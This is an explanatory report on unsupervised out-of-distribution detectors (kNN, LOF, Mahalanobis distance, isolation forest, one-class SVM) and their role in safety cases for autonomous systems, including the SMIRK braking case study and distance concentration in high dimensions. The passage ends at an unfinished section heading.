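# Unsupervised out-of-distribution detectors: why they are easy to explain and hard to scale

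## What an unsupervised out-of-distribution detector does

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that are unlike the data a machine-learning system was trained on. A system that reads camera images can do well on images like those in its training set and badly on others, often with no outward sign of the difference. An OOD detector runs alongside the system and raises an alarm when an unfamiliar input arrives, so that a car can slow down or a robot can call a human operator. Many of the methods come from older work in statistics and data mining, where they are called outlier, anomaly or novelty detection.

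Unsupervised detectors need no labels that mark inputs as familiar or unfamiliar. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) write that unsupervised learning has "few hyper-parameters" (settings people choose before fitting) and that its algorithms are "explainable for providing evidence for safety assurance" but "often do not scale well (for large or high dimensional data)".

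The claim is one sentence in section 3.4 of a long survey. The University of York computer scientists who wrote it cite no source for the claim and state that they generated and analysed no datasets. In the next sentence, they add that unsupervised methods are sensitive to noise because they often make assumptions about the data that may not hold. The first author's page at the University of York (2026) lists the survey as a pre-print. None of this makes the claim wrong, and it draws on long experience with these methods, since Victoria Hodge co-wrote a survey of outlier detection in 2004. But it is still a judgement, and "few settings", "explainable" and "scales badly" each need their own evidence. Explainability matters here because safety engineers have to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

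### From an image to an alarm

Suppose a company trains a pedestrian detector only on daytime images, and a customer drives the car at night. The daytime images are in-distribution (ID) and the night images are out-of-distribution (OOD). Hodge and colleagues use this change to illustrate covariate shift, in which the distribution of the inputs, p(x), changes while the relation between input and label, p(y|x), stays the same. The night images look different, but the pedestrians in them should still be labeled as pedestrians. In a semantic shift, the labels themselves change, for instance because a kind of vehicle appears that had no class in the training set.

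An input is OOD if it is unlike the training data, whether or not it is forbidden or dangerous. Engineers specify the conditions in which the car should work, called its operational design domain. If these include night driving but nobody collected night images, such images are inside the domain but OOD for the model. Hodge and colleagues point out that an OOD input need not be unsafe. The pedestrian detector may still work well on a brightly lit street at night.

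A detector works on a feature vector, a list of numbers that represents one input. The length of the list is its dimension, m. The numbers can be raw measurements, such as the 10,000 pixel values of a 100 by 100 grey image, or the internal output of a trained neural network, which then serves as an encoder. For a simple example, a vector could have just two entries, brightness and contrast, each on a scale from 0 to 100. A typical day frame might be (60, 50) and a night frame (30, 10).

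The detector computes a single number, the score, from the feature vector and compares it with a threshold. In this report, a high score means an unusual input, and the detector flags any input that scores above the threshold. Many papers flip the sign, so that high scores mean familiar inputs. The threshold can be set without OOD data by scoring a batch of ID images and picking the value below which, say, 95% of the scores fall.

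### Five detectors

The simplest detector has almost no fitting stage. It keeps the feature vectors of all N training examples. For a new input z it computes the distance to each of them, sorts the distances and returns the k-th smallest as the score:

rₖ(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

where z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest training vector. This is the k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) distance. With four stored day frames at (54, 42), (60, 50), (63, 54) and (66, 58), a new day frame at (57, 46) lies at distances 5, 5, 10 and 15, so for k = 3 its score is 10. The night frame lies at distances 40, 50, 55 and 60 and scores 55. Any threshold between 10 and 55 tells the two apart.

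Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, applied this score to the features of image-recognition networks. They took the vector from the network's penultimate layer, scaled it to length one and then followed the steps above. The main setting is k, which they chose from ten candidates between 1 and 5,000. They used 50 for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and 200 for CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes. For CIFAR-10, the fitted detector consists of 50,000 training vectors with 512 numbers each.

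A single distance threshold works poorly when ordinary data are dense in one place and sparse in another. *LOF* (Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, 2000) illustrates this with 502 points in a plane: a loose cluster of 400, a tight cluster of 100 and two strays. One stray sits just outside the tight cluster, at a distance smaller than the gaps between neighbours in the loose one. A threshold low enough to catch that stray also flags the whole loose cluster. In the driving example, the tight cluster could be motorway frames, which look much alike, and the loose one city streets.

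Their remedy, the local outlier factor (LOF), compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. The calculation starts from the k-distance of each stored vector o, meaning the distance from o to its own k-th nearest neighbour. The reachability distance of a point p from o is then

reach(p, o) = max{k-distance(o), d(p, o)}

where d is the ordinary distance. Taking the maximum rounds very small distances up and so damps chance fluctuations. The local reachability density, lrd(p), is one divided by the average reachability distance of p from its k nearest neighbours. The score is the average, over those neighbours, of their density relative to that of p:

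LOF(p) = average of lrd(o) / lrd(p)

If a frame has an average reachability distance of 10 and each of its neighbours has an average of 2, their densities are 0.1 and 0.5 respectively, so the frame's score is 5. Points deep inside a cluster score close to 1. Breunig and colleagues prove that if the reachability distances in a cluster differ by at most 10%, a point surrounded by other members scores between about 0.91 and 1.1.

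Local outlier factor (LOF) has one setting, the number of neighbours, which its inventors call MinPts. The version in Weka, an open-source machine-learning toolkit, has two, a minimum and a maximum number of neighbours (10 and 40 by default), and uses the largest factor it finds in that range. The original method ranks the points of a fixed dataset. An OOD detector based on it stores the training vectors with their k-distances and densities, and scores each new input against them.

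The Mahalanobis distance dispenses with the stored examples and keeps a summary. Fitting means computing the mean μ of the training vectors and their covariance matrix Σ, a table of how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The score is

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

which is the distance from the mean in units of the data's own spread. Suppose that day frames average (60, 50), that brightness has a standard deviation of 10 and contrast one of 5, and that the two are uncorrelated. A frame 20 points brighter than average then has distance 2. A frame with 20 points more contrast has distance 4, because contrast rarely strays that far by day. The night frame scores about 8.5. In this plain form there is nothing to choose except the threshold, and only μ and Σ remain after fitting, however many examples went in.

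Neural-network researchers mostly use a variant that needs class labels. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) computes a mean for each class and a single shared covariance matrix, then scores an input by its distance to the nearest class mean. The full version has more settings, since it also adds a small perturbation of size ε to each test image and combines the scores of several layers, with weights fitted on validation samples.

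Both forms assume that the data form elliptical clouds, one for the whole set or one for each class, and the evidence for this assumption is mixed. When Lee and colleagues assigned each image to the class with the nearest mean, they got about the same accuracy as from the network's own output layer. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call this surprising and read it as support for the assumption. Sun and colleagues ran a statistical test on the feature vectors and rejected normality for every class, which supports the York group's warning about assumptions in this case. Both findings can be right, because class means can lie far enough apart for good classification even when the clouds around them have the wrong shape. A distance measured in units of spread, however, depends on that shape.

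Fei Tony Liu, Kai Ming Ting and Zhi-Hua Zhou took another route in 2008 with the isolation forest, which measures how easily random cuts separate a point from the rest. The algorithm draws a random subsample of n training vectors. It picks a feature at random, then a random split value between that feature's minimum and maximum, and divides the subsample in two. It repeats this on each part until every vector stands alone, which yields one tree, and it grows many trees from different subsamples. A new input follows the splits down each tree, and h(x) is the number of splits on the way. Unusual inputs end up in thinly populated regions, where the paths are short. The score is

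s(x) = 2^(−E[h(x)] / c(n))

where E[h(x)] is the average over the trees and c(n) is the average path length that one would expect for n points. For a subsample of 256, c(n) is about 10.2. A night frame that takes four splits on average scores 0.76, and a day frame that takes twelve scores 0.44. Scores near 1 point to an anomaly, and scores below 0.5 to an ordinary input. People choose the number of trees and the size of the subsample. Afterwards only the trees remain, with their features and split values, and the training vectors can go.

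The one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around the training data. It relies on a kernel, a function that measures how similar two vectors are. The usual choice is K(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), which equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The kernel corresponds to an inner product in another space, which the data enter through a mapping Φ. Fitting solves an optimisation problem there:

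minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/νN) Σ ξᵢ, subject to w·Φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

The solution is a plane, set by w and ρ, that keeps as far as it can from the origin while most training vectors lie beyond it. Each ξᵢ is a penalty for a vector that falls short. Back in the original space the plane becomes a closed curve around the data. The solution also attaches a weight αᵢ to each training vector, often zero, and the score of a new input is

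ρ − Σ αᵢ K(xᵢ, x)

which is positive outside the boundary. The setting ν, between 0 and 1, is a ceiling on the share of training vectors outside the boundary and also a floor on the share with non-zero weight. With ν = 0.05 and 50,000 examples, the detector has to keep at least 2,500 vectors, together with their weights and ρ. The other choices are the kernel and its width γ. A large γ wraps the boundary tightly around individual frames, and a small one gives a loose blob. Support vector data description, a close relative, fits the smallest sphere around the data and reaches the same boundary with this kernel.

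### Measuring detection

Two metrics appear in almost every comparison of detectors. In a made-up example with ten frames, the five day frames score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, and the five night frames score 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input gets a more anomalous score than a random ID input. Pairing each night frame with each day frame gives 25 pairs. The night frames with scores 5 and 6 each have a more anomalous score than four of the day frames, and the other three night frames have a more anomalous score than all five. The night frame's score is therefore more anomalous in 23 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 92%. A detector that scored at random would reach about 50%.

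FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. Accepting four of the five day frames gives only 80%, so the threshold has to rise to 7 to include the fifth. The detector then also accepts the night frames that scored 5 and 6, which makes FPR95 2 out of 5, or 40%. Both errors come from one odd day frame. If it had scored 4.5, AUROC would be 100% and FPR95 would be zero. A detector can therefore have an excellent AUROC and still miss a large share of OOD inputs at a practical threshold.

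The meaning of "false positive" in FPR95 (false positive rate) depends on which class is treated as positive. Sun and colleagues treat ID as positive, so an OOD image mistaken for ID is a false positive. Hodge and colleagues call the same mistake a false negative. They argue that for a safety-critical system a low rate of this mistake matters more than a high AUROC, though too many false alarms slow the system down and lead operators to distrust it. Lee and colleagues instead report the share of OOD images detected, so their 90.9% on one pair of image sets is an FPR95 of 9.1%.

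Any such figure depends on which OOD inputs the testers chose. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the ID data, while far-OOD inputs clearly differ from it. For the daytime pedestrian detector, a frame from early dusk is near-OOD and a frame from an unlit road at midnight is far-OOD. Detection performance can differ greatly between the two. With one encoder trained on CIFAR-10, the kNN detector of Sun and colleagues had an FPR95 of 2.42% on photographs of house numbers and 38.83% on CIFAR-100, whose images are similar in kind to the training images. Hodge and colleagues list this gap among the field's open problems. They also use near-OOD to mean new classes and far-OOD to mean covariate shift. In that sense, the dusk frame would be far-OOD, however closely it resembled the ID data.

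### What "unsupervised" covers

Strictly, an unsupervised method uses no labels at all. In the version Hodge and colleagues describe, the training set is a plain list of vectors, an algorithm groups them into clusters, and OOD data show up as clusters with at most a few members. Much of the work on neural networks uses "unsupervised" more loosely, to mean that nobody labelled any input as OOD. These methods may still rely heavily on class labels. Sun and colleagues train some encoders with a loss that rewards the network for naming the right class and others with a loss that draws images of the same class together. Both losses need class labels, so the labels shape the space in which the nearest-neighbour search later measures distance.

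In the looser, more practical sense, a detector is unsupervised if it is fit without labels marking inputs as in-distribution (ID) or out-of-distribution (OOD). Whether the encoder was trained with class labels is a separate fact to record.

In the York survey's own scheme, a supervised detector learns from inputs labelled ID or OOD. A semi-supervised detector has only a few labels, or an implicit label because all its training data are ID. Taken literally, the implicit-label definition would make all five detectors above semi-supervised whenever someone has chosen daytime images as the training set. In practice, the survey classifies detectors case by case. An important case is the autoencoder, a network that compresses an input to a short code and rebuilds the input from it, so a poor reconstruction suggests an OOD input.

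| Method | Place in the York survey | Labels behind it |
|---|---|---|
| kNN distance on network features (Sun and colleagues) | Unsupervised | Class labels, for the encoder |
| Mahalanobis distance to class means (Lee and colleagues) | Supervised | Class labels, for the encoder and the means |
| Autoencoder reconstruction error | Semi-supervised | None beyond the choice of ID data |
| Reconstruction error with Mahalanobis distance on the code | Semi-supervised in one section, unsupervised in another | None beyond the choice of ID data |
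| Isolation forest | Supervised on a network's hidden layers, unsupervised on an agent's time series | None for the forest itself |
| Support vector data description | Semi-supervised | None beyond the choice of ID data |

The scheme classifies a detector whose encoder was trained on class labels as unsupervised, but not a plain autoencoder, which needs no class labels. It also puts the detectors of Sun and colleagues and of Lee and colleagues in different categories, although neither needs ID or OOD labels to compute its basic score.

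How well the claim holds depends on which methods count as unsupervised. If autoencoders are included, as they would be in the strict sense, "few hyper-parameters" becomes hard to defend, because someone has to choose the layers, the length of the code and the training schedule. The complaint about scaling also becomes weaker, since Hodge and colleagues themselves describe a detector, built from an autoencoder and a one-class boundary, that handles high-dimensional time series. If kNN distance on network features stays where they put it, the method has one main setting only if the encoder's settings are left out. For the version with the same-class loss, Sun and colleagues also had to fix 500 passes through the data, a batch size of 1,024, a temperature of 0.1 and a learning-rate schedule. The claim fits best when the detector is one of the five in its plain form and works on raw measurements.

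## The view that simple detectors make good safety evidence

A safety case has to persuade people who did not build the system. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, define certification as a procedure in which a third party confirms in writing that a product meets its requirements. Based on 217 papers published between 2015 and 2020, they identify explainability as one of the main pillars of certifying machine learning, along with robustness, uncertainty and verification. Simple detectors are appealing because an assessor can recompute a Mahalanobis distance with a few lines of code and see which measurements made it large, and so has to take less on trust than with a neural network.

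### Where a detector enters the argument

A safety case begins with a claim, for example that a car brakes for pedestrians on rural roads by day. An argument splits the claim into smaller ones until evidence, such as a test report or a design review, can support each of them. Every claim holds only for a stated operational design domain. Hodge and colleagues describe how machine learning fits into this structure. Engineers work out how each learned component could contribute to a hazard and set safety requirements for it. Independent testers check these requirements, and the finished case must be approved before deployment and maintained afterwards.

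Test results support a claim only if the inputs in service resemble the inputs in the tests. An OOD detector helps engineers check that assumption, starting when they collect data. They can score new frames from the operating domain against the training set, and high scores point to kinds of input that the training set has too few examples of. The York survey gives the example of a traffic-sign recogniser for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the operating domain, whereas a rare European sign is inside it but may appear in too few training images for the model to learn it. Both may get high scores, so somebody has to find out why a score is high before deciding whether to raise an alarm, as for the Chinese sign, or collect more data, as for the European one.

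During verification, testers can use the scores to find parts of the operating domain that the model covers poorly, and release can depend on the detector's accuracy. Hodge and colleagues want numerical requirements, such as a minimum detection rate at a stated false-alarm rate, where developers might otherwise promise only "a robust OOD detector". In operation, the detector raises alarms on single inputs, and a steady rise in alarms is a reason to retrain the model and revise the safety case.

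### What an assessor can inspect

The kNN distance can be explained with training examples. The assessor looks up the k stored inputs closest to the flagged one and compares them by eye. If the closest neighbours of a night frame are all day frames from similar streets, the training data clearly lacks similar night frames. The same check works on inputs that the detector accepted, where it may matter more because nobody would otherwise look at a missed OOD input. If an accepted frame and its neighbours show quite different scenes, the features leave out something important.

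The Mahalanobis distance needs a little algebra. Suppose that a detector checks objects in front of a car with two features, how close the object is according to the radar and how tall it looks in the camera image. Engineers standardise both, so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the training data. Close pedestrians look tall, and the two features have a correlation of 0.9. The squared distance is then

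d² = (x₁² − 1.8x₁x₂ + x₂²) / 0.19

where x₁ is closeness, x₂ is height and 0.19 is 1 − 0.9². A close object that looks tall, at (2, 2), gets 0.8 / 0.19, or about 4.2. A close object that looks short, at (2, −2), gets 15.2 / 0.19, which is 80. None of these values is odd alone, since each lies only two standard deviations from the average, but a close object hardly ever looks short. If the data followed a normal distribution, 5% of ID inputs would have a squared distance above 6.0, so a threshold there accepts (2, 2) and rejects (2, −2).

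The same formula can be rearranged to show where the 80 comes from:

d² = x₁² + (x₂ − 0.9x₁)² / 0.19

The first term measures how unusual the closeness is, and the second measures how far the height is from the value that the closeness predicts. For the rejected object the terms are 4 and 76, because an object this close should look 1.8 standard deviations taller than average and this one looks 2 standard deviations shorter than average. For the accepted object they are 4 and 0.2. An assessor can tell from the split that the rejected object's readings disagree, but not which of them is wrong, because starting from height instead of closeness gives the same two numbers with the roles swapped.

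An isolation forest gives an explanation closer to a rule. One tree might separate the rejected object with two cuts, closeness above 1.2 and then height below −0.5, meaning "close but short". But the score averages over many trees, often a hundred, and a different random seed gives different cuts. In practice, the assessor gets a tally of the features the trees cut on most often.

Explanations like these can reveal that an alarm has the wrong cause. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a ground robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling may look unfamiliar to a detector, although its colour makes no difference to the task. With named features, an engineer can trace the alarm to the ceiling and leave that feature out. This is much harder with an encoder's output, because its entries have no names. An explanation also covers only why a detector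 raised one alarm, whereas the requirements in a safety case mostly concern how often the detector raises an alarm when it should.

### The SMIRK safety case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the machine-learning part of SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. The safety case follows AMLAS, a University of York method that prescribes 34 pieces of documentation and evidence. Paterson and Habli, two of the York survey's three authors, helped write AMLAS. SMIRK's operating domain is deliberately limited to single-lane country roads in clear daylight, with no other traffic, at most one pedestrian and a top speed of 70 km/h.

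The main requirement is that the car brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. A radar first finds an object less than four seconds from impact. A neural network, YOLOv5, then checks the camera image for a pedestrian, and if it finds one, an OOD detector checks the image before the car brakes. To meet the "only if" half of the requirement, the detector has to reject inputs that do not resemble the training data, so that the car does not brake hard for a traffic cone. The project's hazard analysis rated such "ghost braking" as potentially fatal and impossible for the driver to counteract.

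An alarm in SMIRK cancels the braking, so a false alarm about a real pedestrian means that the car does not brake. In many other systems, an alarm makes the vehicle more cautious, and a false alarm only causes a delay. SMIRK's designers also decided that once the detector rejects an object, it stays rejected, whatever later frames contain.

The detector is an autoencoder that compresses the part of the image around the detected object by 96.66%, to a code of 1,024 numbers, and then reconstructs it. The score is the mean squared difference between the input and its reconstruction. The team set the threshold at 0.004, roughly the value at which the detector rejected as many validation images as there were outliers in the validation set. They switched the detector off for objects closer than 10 m because it could not reliably tell cylinders from pedestrians at short range.

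Engineers from a partner company who had not worked on the model then tested it on 208,884 images of pedestrians and shapes that the developers had not used. The pedestrians were a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker, and the shapes were cubes and pyramids.

| Measure on the verification images | Limit | Network alone | With the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
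| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame windows with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone exceeds the limit on false positives, and adding the detector brings the figure well below it. The detector rejected every cube and pyramid. Most of the remaining false positives were distant children whom the network had boxed inaccurately, and braking for them would be right. The argument therefore depends on the detector, which also made every other figure worse. The figure in the last row is the closest to its limit. The list of requirements allows two or more misses in only 1% of windows, but the results use a limit of 3%. With the detector, the system meets only the 3% limit.

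The detector added 2,762 missed pedestrians, 2,546 of them images of the construction worker. The developers had trained it on two men and a woman in casual and business clothes, so it rejected the worker as unlike its training data, even though road workers belong to SMIRK's operating domain. All the added misses lie within 50 m of the car. Since the three pedestrians in these images walked the same scripted routes, each should account for about a third of the roughly 87,000 pedestrian images at that range. On this estimate, the system missed almost 9% of the worker's images, which is above the 7% limit that the safety case applies to all pedestrians together. Borg and colleagues single out children as the most troublesome group, but only 203 of the added misses were images of children. In the simulated drives, the car braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, including four with the construction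 worker, and it never braked for a shape.

A simpler detector would have made this problem easier to find. If SMIRK had used kNN distance on the same image crops, each rejected picture of the worker would have come with its closest training pictures, and an assessor would have seen that none of them showed anyone in work clothes. An autoencoder can show where its reconstruction failed, which hints at the clothes but not at what the training set lacks. The developers would also have had to justify only a value for k and a distance measure, instead of a network design, a training run and a code length they had limited to save graphics memory.

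The argument would have had the same structure with any detector that rejected shapes and accepted pedestrians at the tested rates. Borg and colleagues state that SMIRK's models do not actively explain their outputs, and they completed the safety case anyway. It is also unclear whether a simpler detector would have reached those rates. When the team fed whole camera images to the autoencoder, the background outweighed the differences between shapes and pedestrians. They link this failure to the known difficulties of unsupervised methods in high dimensions.

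### Bounding the false-alarm rate

The false-alarm rate is the easier of the two error rates to establish, because engineers can usually collect more ID data. They run the detector on ID inputs that weren't used to fit it and count how many it flags. If it flags none of 3,000 independent inputs, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%, because at any higher rate the chance of seeing no flags would be less than 5%.

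Conformal prediction uses a similar sample to choose the threshold, so that the bound holds from the start. Let n be the number of held-out ID inputs and α the false-alarm rate that the engineers will tolerate. They sort the n scores from lowest to highest and take as the threshold the score at position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 99 and α = 5%, this is the 95th score. The proof is short. If a new ID input comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 100 scores. It exceeds the threshold only if it has one of the top five ranks, and the probability of that is 5%. The argument requires no particular shape for the data, so it rescues the Mahalanobis distance when the normal distribution is a poor fit and the theoretical threshold is wrong.

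The 5% is an average over all the samples the engineers might have drawn. With any one sample of 99 held-out inputs, the true rate could easily be 3% or 8%, while with 999 it will usually be within about 1.5 percentage points of 5%. The held-out inputs also have to be comparable with the later ones. A hundred consecutive video frames of one person carry little more information than a single frame, and the engineers could not have anticipated the construction worker from a sample of the three people in SMIRK's development data.

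The proof uses no information about OOD inputs, so it cannot limit how many of them the detector misses. A detector that ignores its input and returns a random number would meet the bound exactly, flagging 5% of ID inputs, but would miss 95% of OOD inputs. To estimate missed inputs, engineers have to test with OOD examples, and the result applies to examples of that kind. SMIRK's tests with cubes and pyramids are weak evidence that it would flag a plastic bag or a deer. Borg and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which arises because only scripted objects appear on the simulated road.

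A conformal threshold is good evidence for a safety case. But it works with any score, including an autoencoder's, so it gives no reason to prefer a simple detector.

### Errors on familiar inputs

Even a detector that flagged every out-of-distribution (OOD) input would miss any mistakes the model made on familiar inputs, and it would also flag any unfamiliar inputs the model got right. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that the real purpose of a run-time monitor is to catch wrong predictions and that OOD detection is only a proxy for this.

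They paired each of three ID image sets with nine OOD sets. The ID sets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Three of the OOD sets contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to make a network fail. Using two network architectures gave 54 tests. They knew which set each image came from, so they could simulate a perfect OOD detector and count how many of the network's errors it rejected. In the 18 tests with new classes, the median share of errors rejected was below 93%. The results for altered images and adversarial attacks were worse.

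The undetected errors are all on ID images, so the percentage depends on how many ID images the test contains. If a network classifies 92% of 10,000 ID images correctly, it makes 800 errors on them. On 10,000 images of new classes, it is always wrong. A perfect OOD detector catches those 10,000 errors and misses the other 800, or 7% of the total. If only one image in a hundred is OOD, every 10,000 images produce 100 errors on OOD images and 792 on ID images, and the perfect detector misses 89% of the errors. Traffic is more like the second mixture, because ordinary frames far outnumber strange ones, so the figure of 7% probably understates the problem.

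A perfect OOD detector rejects correct predictions as well as errors. On CIFAR-10 images at the brightness setting used in the tests, one network still classified 55% correctly, but a perfect detector would reject all of these images. Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors and found that OOD tests were a poor guide to which caught the most errors. Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors but was not the most sensitive in the OOD comparison. It is a very simple detector that draws the smallest boxes containing the training features and rejects anything outside them.

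These results are damaging if a safety case relies on the detector to show that accepted outputs are correct. But a detector can support a narrower claim, that the system notices when its inputs leave the conditions in which engineers tested it. Evidence about correctness then comes from verification. Let q be the share of inputs in service that are OOD, e the model's error rate on ID inputs and μ the share of OOD inputs that the detector misses. The share of all inputs on which an error goes undetected is at most

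(1 − q)e + qμ

Tests on ID data measure e, and the detector is meant to keep μ small. A perfect detector has μ = 0 but still leaves a remainder of up to (1 − q)e, which Guérin and colleagues measured. That remainder can be acceptable if the safety case limits it, as SMIRK's does with its 7% limit for missed pedestrians. Similarly, Hodge and colleagues criticise authors who treat ID as safe and OOD as unsafe, and add that a safety case written for the intended domain guarantees nothing outside it.

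The narrower claim suits simple detectors well. A kNN distance measures resemblance to the training data directly, and the neighbours it returns are evidence of how close that resemblance is. But the claim needs a clear line between ID and OOD, and Guérin and colleagues doubt that there is one. In their brightness example, accuracy falls from 94% on the original images to 80% at a factor of 2 and 55% at a factor of 3, with no obvious place to draw the line. If the detector accepts images at a factor of 2, an error rate measured on the originals is too low for them. The remedy is to include such borderline images in the verification set and to state in the operating domain how much brightening the claim covers.

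## The view that high dimension itself defeats distance and density

A nearest-neighbour detector works only if distance to the training data separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. It did in the earlier example with two features, where the night frame scored more than five times as high as the day frame. Database researchers argued in the 1990s that such differences shrink as the number of features grows, almost regardless of what the features describe. If that were true without exception, the problem the York survey describes with high-dimensional data would follow from geometry, and no choice of k or threshold would help.

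### Distance concentration

Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved the theorem that later work relies on. Draw n data points and one query point (the new input) independently at random, and let the dimension m grow while n stays fixed. Let d be the distance from the query to a data point, and p any positive constant. If

Var(dᵖ) / (E[dᵖ])² → 0

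then, for every ε > 0, the probability that the farthest data point is at most 1 + ε times as far away as the nearest tends to 1. The fraction is called the relative variance, and it measures how much distances vary compared with their size. When it vanishes, all the data points end up at almost the same distance from the query. This is distance concentration.

The proof divides each dᵖ by its average. The result has an average of 1 and, by the condition, a variance that tends to zero, so it is increasingly likely to be close to 1. Because n is fixed, the chance that at least one of the n results is far from 1 also tends to zero. The smallest and the largest are then both close to 1, and so is their ratio.

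Suppose that every feature is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. For one feature, the squared difference between two points has mean 1/6 and variance 7/180. Over m features, the squared distance has mean m/6 and variance 7m/180, which makes the relative variance 1.4/m and meets the condition. The distance itself averages about √(m/6), and its standard deviation is roughly that of the squared distance divided by twice the distance:

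√(7m/180) / (2√(m/6)) ≈ 0.24

The dimension cancels out, so adding features moves the points further apart without changing the differences between distances. The spread therefore falls from about 19% of the mean at m = 10 to 5.9% at m = 100 and 1.9% at m = 1,000. The formula for the mean, √(m/6), is already close at low dimension. At m = 10 it gives 1.29, while a simulation of ten million pairs in MathWorks' *How Far Apart Are Two Random Points in a Hypercube?* (2017) gives 1.2675. The exact values in MathWorld's *Hypercube Line Picking* are also just below the formula's.

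The contrast between the nearest and farthest points falls fastest over the first few dimensions. Beyer and colleagues simulated a million uniformly distributed points and averaged the results over 1,000 queries. In one dimension, the farthest point was about ten million times as far from the query as the nearest. At ten dimensions this ratio had fallen by a factor of about a million, and at twenty it was only 4. They also tested about 13,500 real images, each described by 64 numbers derived from its colours. For 15% of queries, at least half of all the images lay within three times the distance to the nearest one. When they used the distance to the tenth-nearest image instead, this was true for 50% of queries, so a larger k leaves less contrast.

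The theorem gives a limit but no rate, and the rate depends heavily on the data. One case that Beyer and colleagues list as meeting the condition has independent normal features with variances 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The relative variance of the squared distance goes to zero there only about as fast as 1/(ln m)². At m = 1,000 it is 0.059, about the same as for 24 uniform features. A thousand features with unequal variances can therefore cause much less trouble than a thousand with equal variances.

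Some data never meet the condition. If the points lie on a flat plane inside a space of 100 dimensions, the simulated distances behave as they do in one or two dimensions. Durrant and Kabán, in *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful*, proved the converse of the theorem: given a large enough sample, distances concentrate only if the relative variance goes to zero. They then looked for realistic data in which it stays positive. In their simplest model, every feature depends on one hidden quantity y and has its own noise. For a camera frame, y could be the strength of the daylight, which brightens all the pixels. With y uniform between 0 and 2 and equal weights, the relative variance of the squared distance from the origin settles at 0.8 without noise and at 0.26 with noise of variance 1 as the number of features grows. Distances lose contrast when features are independent because the features'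 fluctuations average out, and a shared cause prevents this.

Durrant and Kabán also compared real datasets. In a set of 25 tumour samples with 9,857 gene measurements each, half of the other samples lay within about 1.3 times the distance to the nearest one, for every sample. Distances in a collection of 1,740 conference papers, described by 13,649 word features, showed far more contrast. The comparison supports their view that dimension alone does not determine how concentrated distances are, but the datasets also differ in size, and a nearest neighbour among 1,739 papers will tend to be closer than one among 24 tumour samples. Across the three gene datasets they tested, which had 25, 42 and 72 samples, distances were also less concentrated when there were more samples.

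A detector can work even when distances concentrate fully. The theorem in "When Is 'Nearest Neighbor' Meaningful?" compares distances from a single query, whereas a detector compares the scores of different queries. The theorem allows queries and data to follow different distributions, so it can hold separately for ID and OOD queries, with distances that bunch around a different value in each case. Suppose inputs have 1,000 uniform features, and every feature is shifted up by 0.5 in OOD inputs. Distances to the training points then bunch around 12.9 for an ID query and 20.4 for an OOD query, with a spread of about 0.3 or less in both cases. A threshold of 16 therefore separates the two almost perfectly, although neither query has a neighbour much closer than the rest.

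In this example, concentration harms the explanation more than the score. If thousands of training frames are almost equally far from a flagged input, small amounts of noise determine which ones appear as its closest neighbours, and an assessor learns little from comparing the pictures. Beyer and colleagues point out that in clustered data, a query inside a cluster has meaningful neighbours, the members of that cluster, but for a query outside every cluster, even the choice of the nearest cluster may be arbitrary. OOD inputs usually fall outside every cluster.

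### Density scores

LOF computes its densities from distances between neighbours. If those distances are all nearly equal, so are the densities, and every score approaches 1. Angiulli (2019), in *CFOF*, proves that the classic distance-based and density-based outlier scores concentrate in this way, even if the dataset grows without limit. The effect sets in more slowly for data with high kurtosis, meaning heavy tails.

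Angiulli's own score, the concentration free outlier factor (CFOF), is based on which points have x as a neighbour, rather than on x's own neighbours. It finds the smallest k′ such that at least a chosen share of the points in the dataset have x among their k′ nearest neighbours, then divides k′ by the size of the dataset. In one example with 14 points and a required count of three, an isolated point needs k′ = 10 and so scores 0.71. Angiulli proves that these scores keep their spread in any number of dimensions as long as the kurtosis exceeds 1, which excludes only distributions with no outliers at all, such as fair coin flips.

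CFOF uses the order of distances and ignores their size. The proof therefore counts against the strong form of the view, because the order is still informative when the ratios between distances are close to 1. AUROC also depends only on the order of scores, so a detector whose scores run from 12.9 to 13.1 can have the same AUROC as one whose scores run from 1 to 100.

### Neighbourhoods that are no longer local

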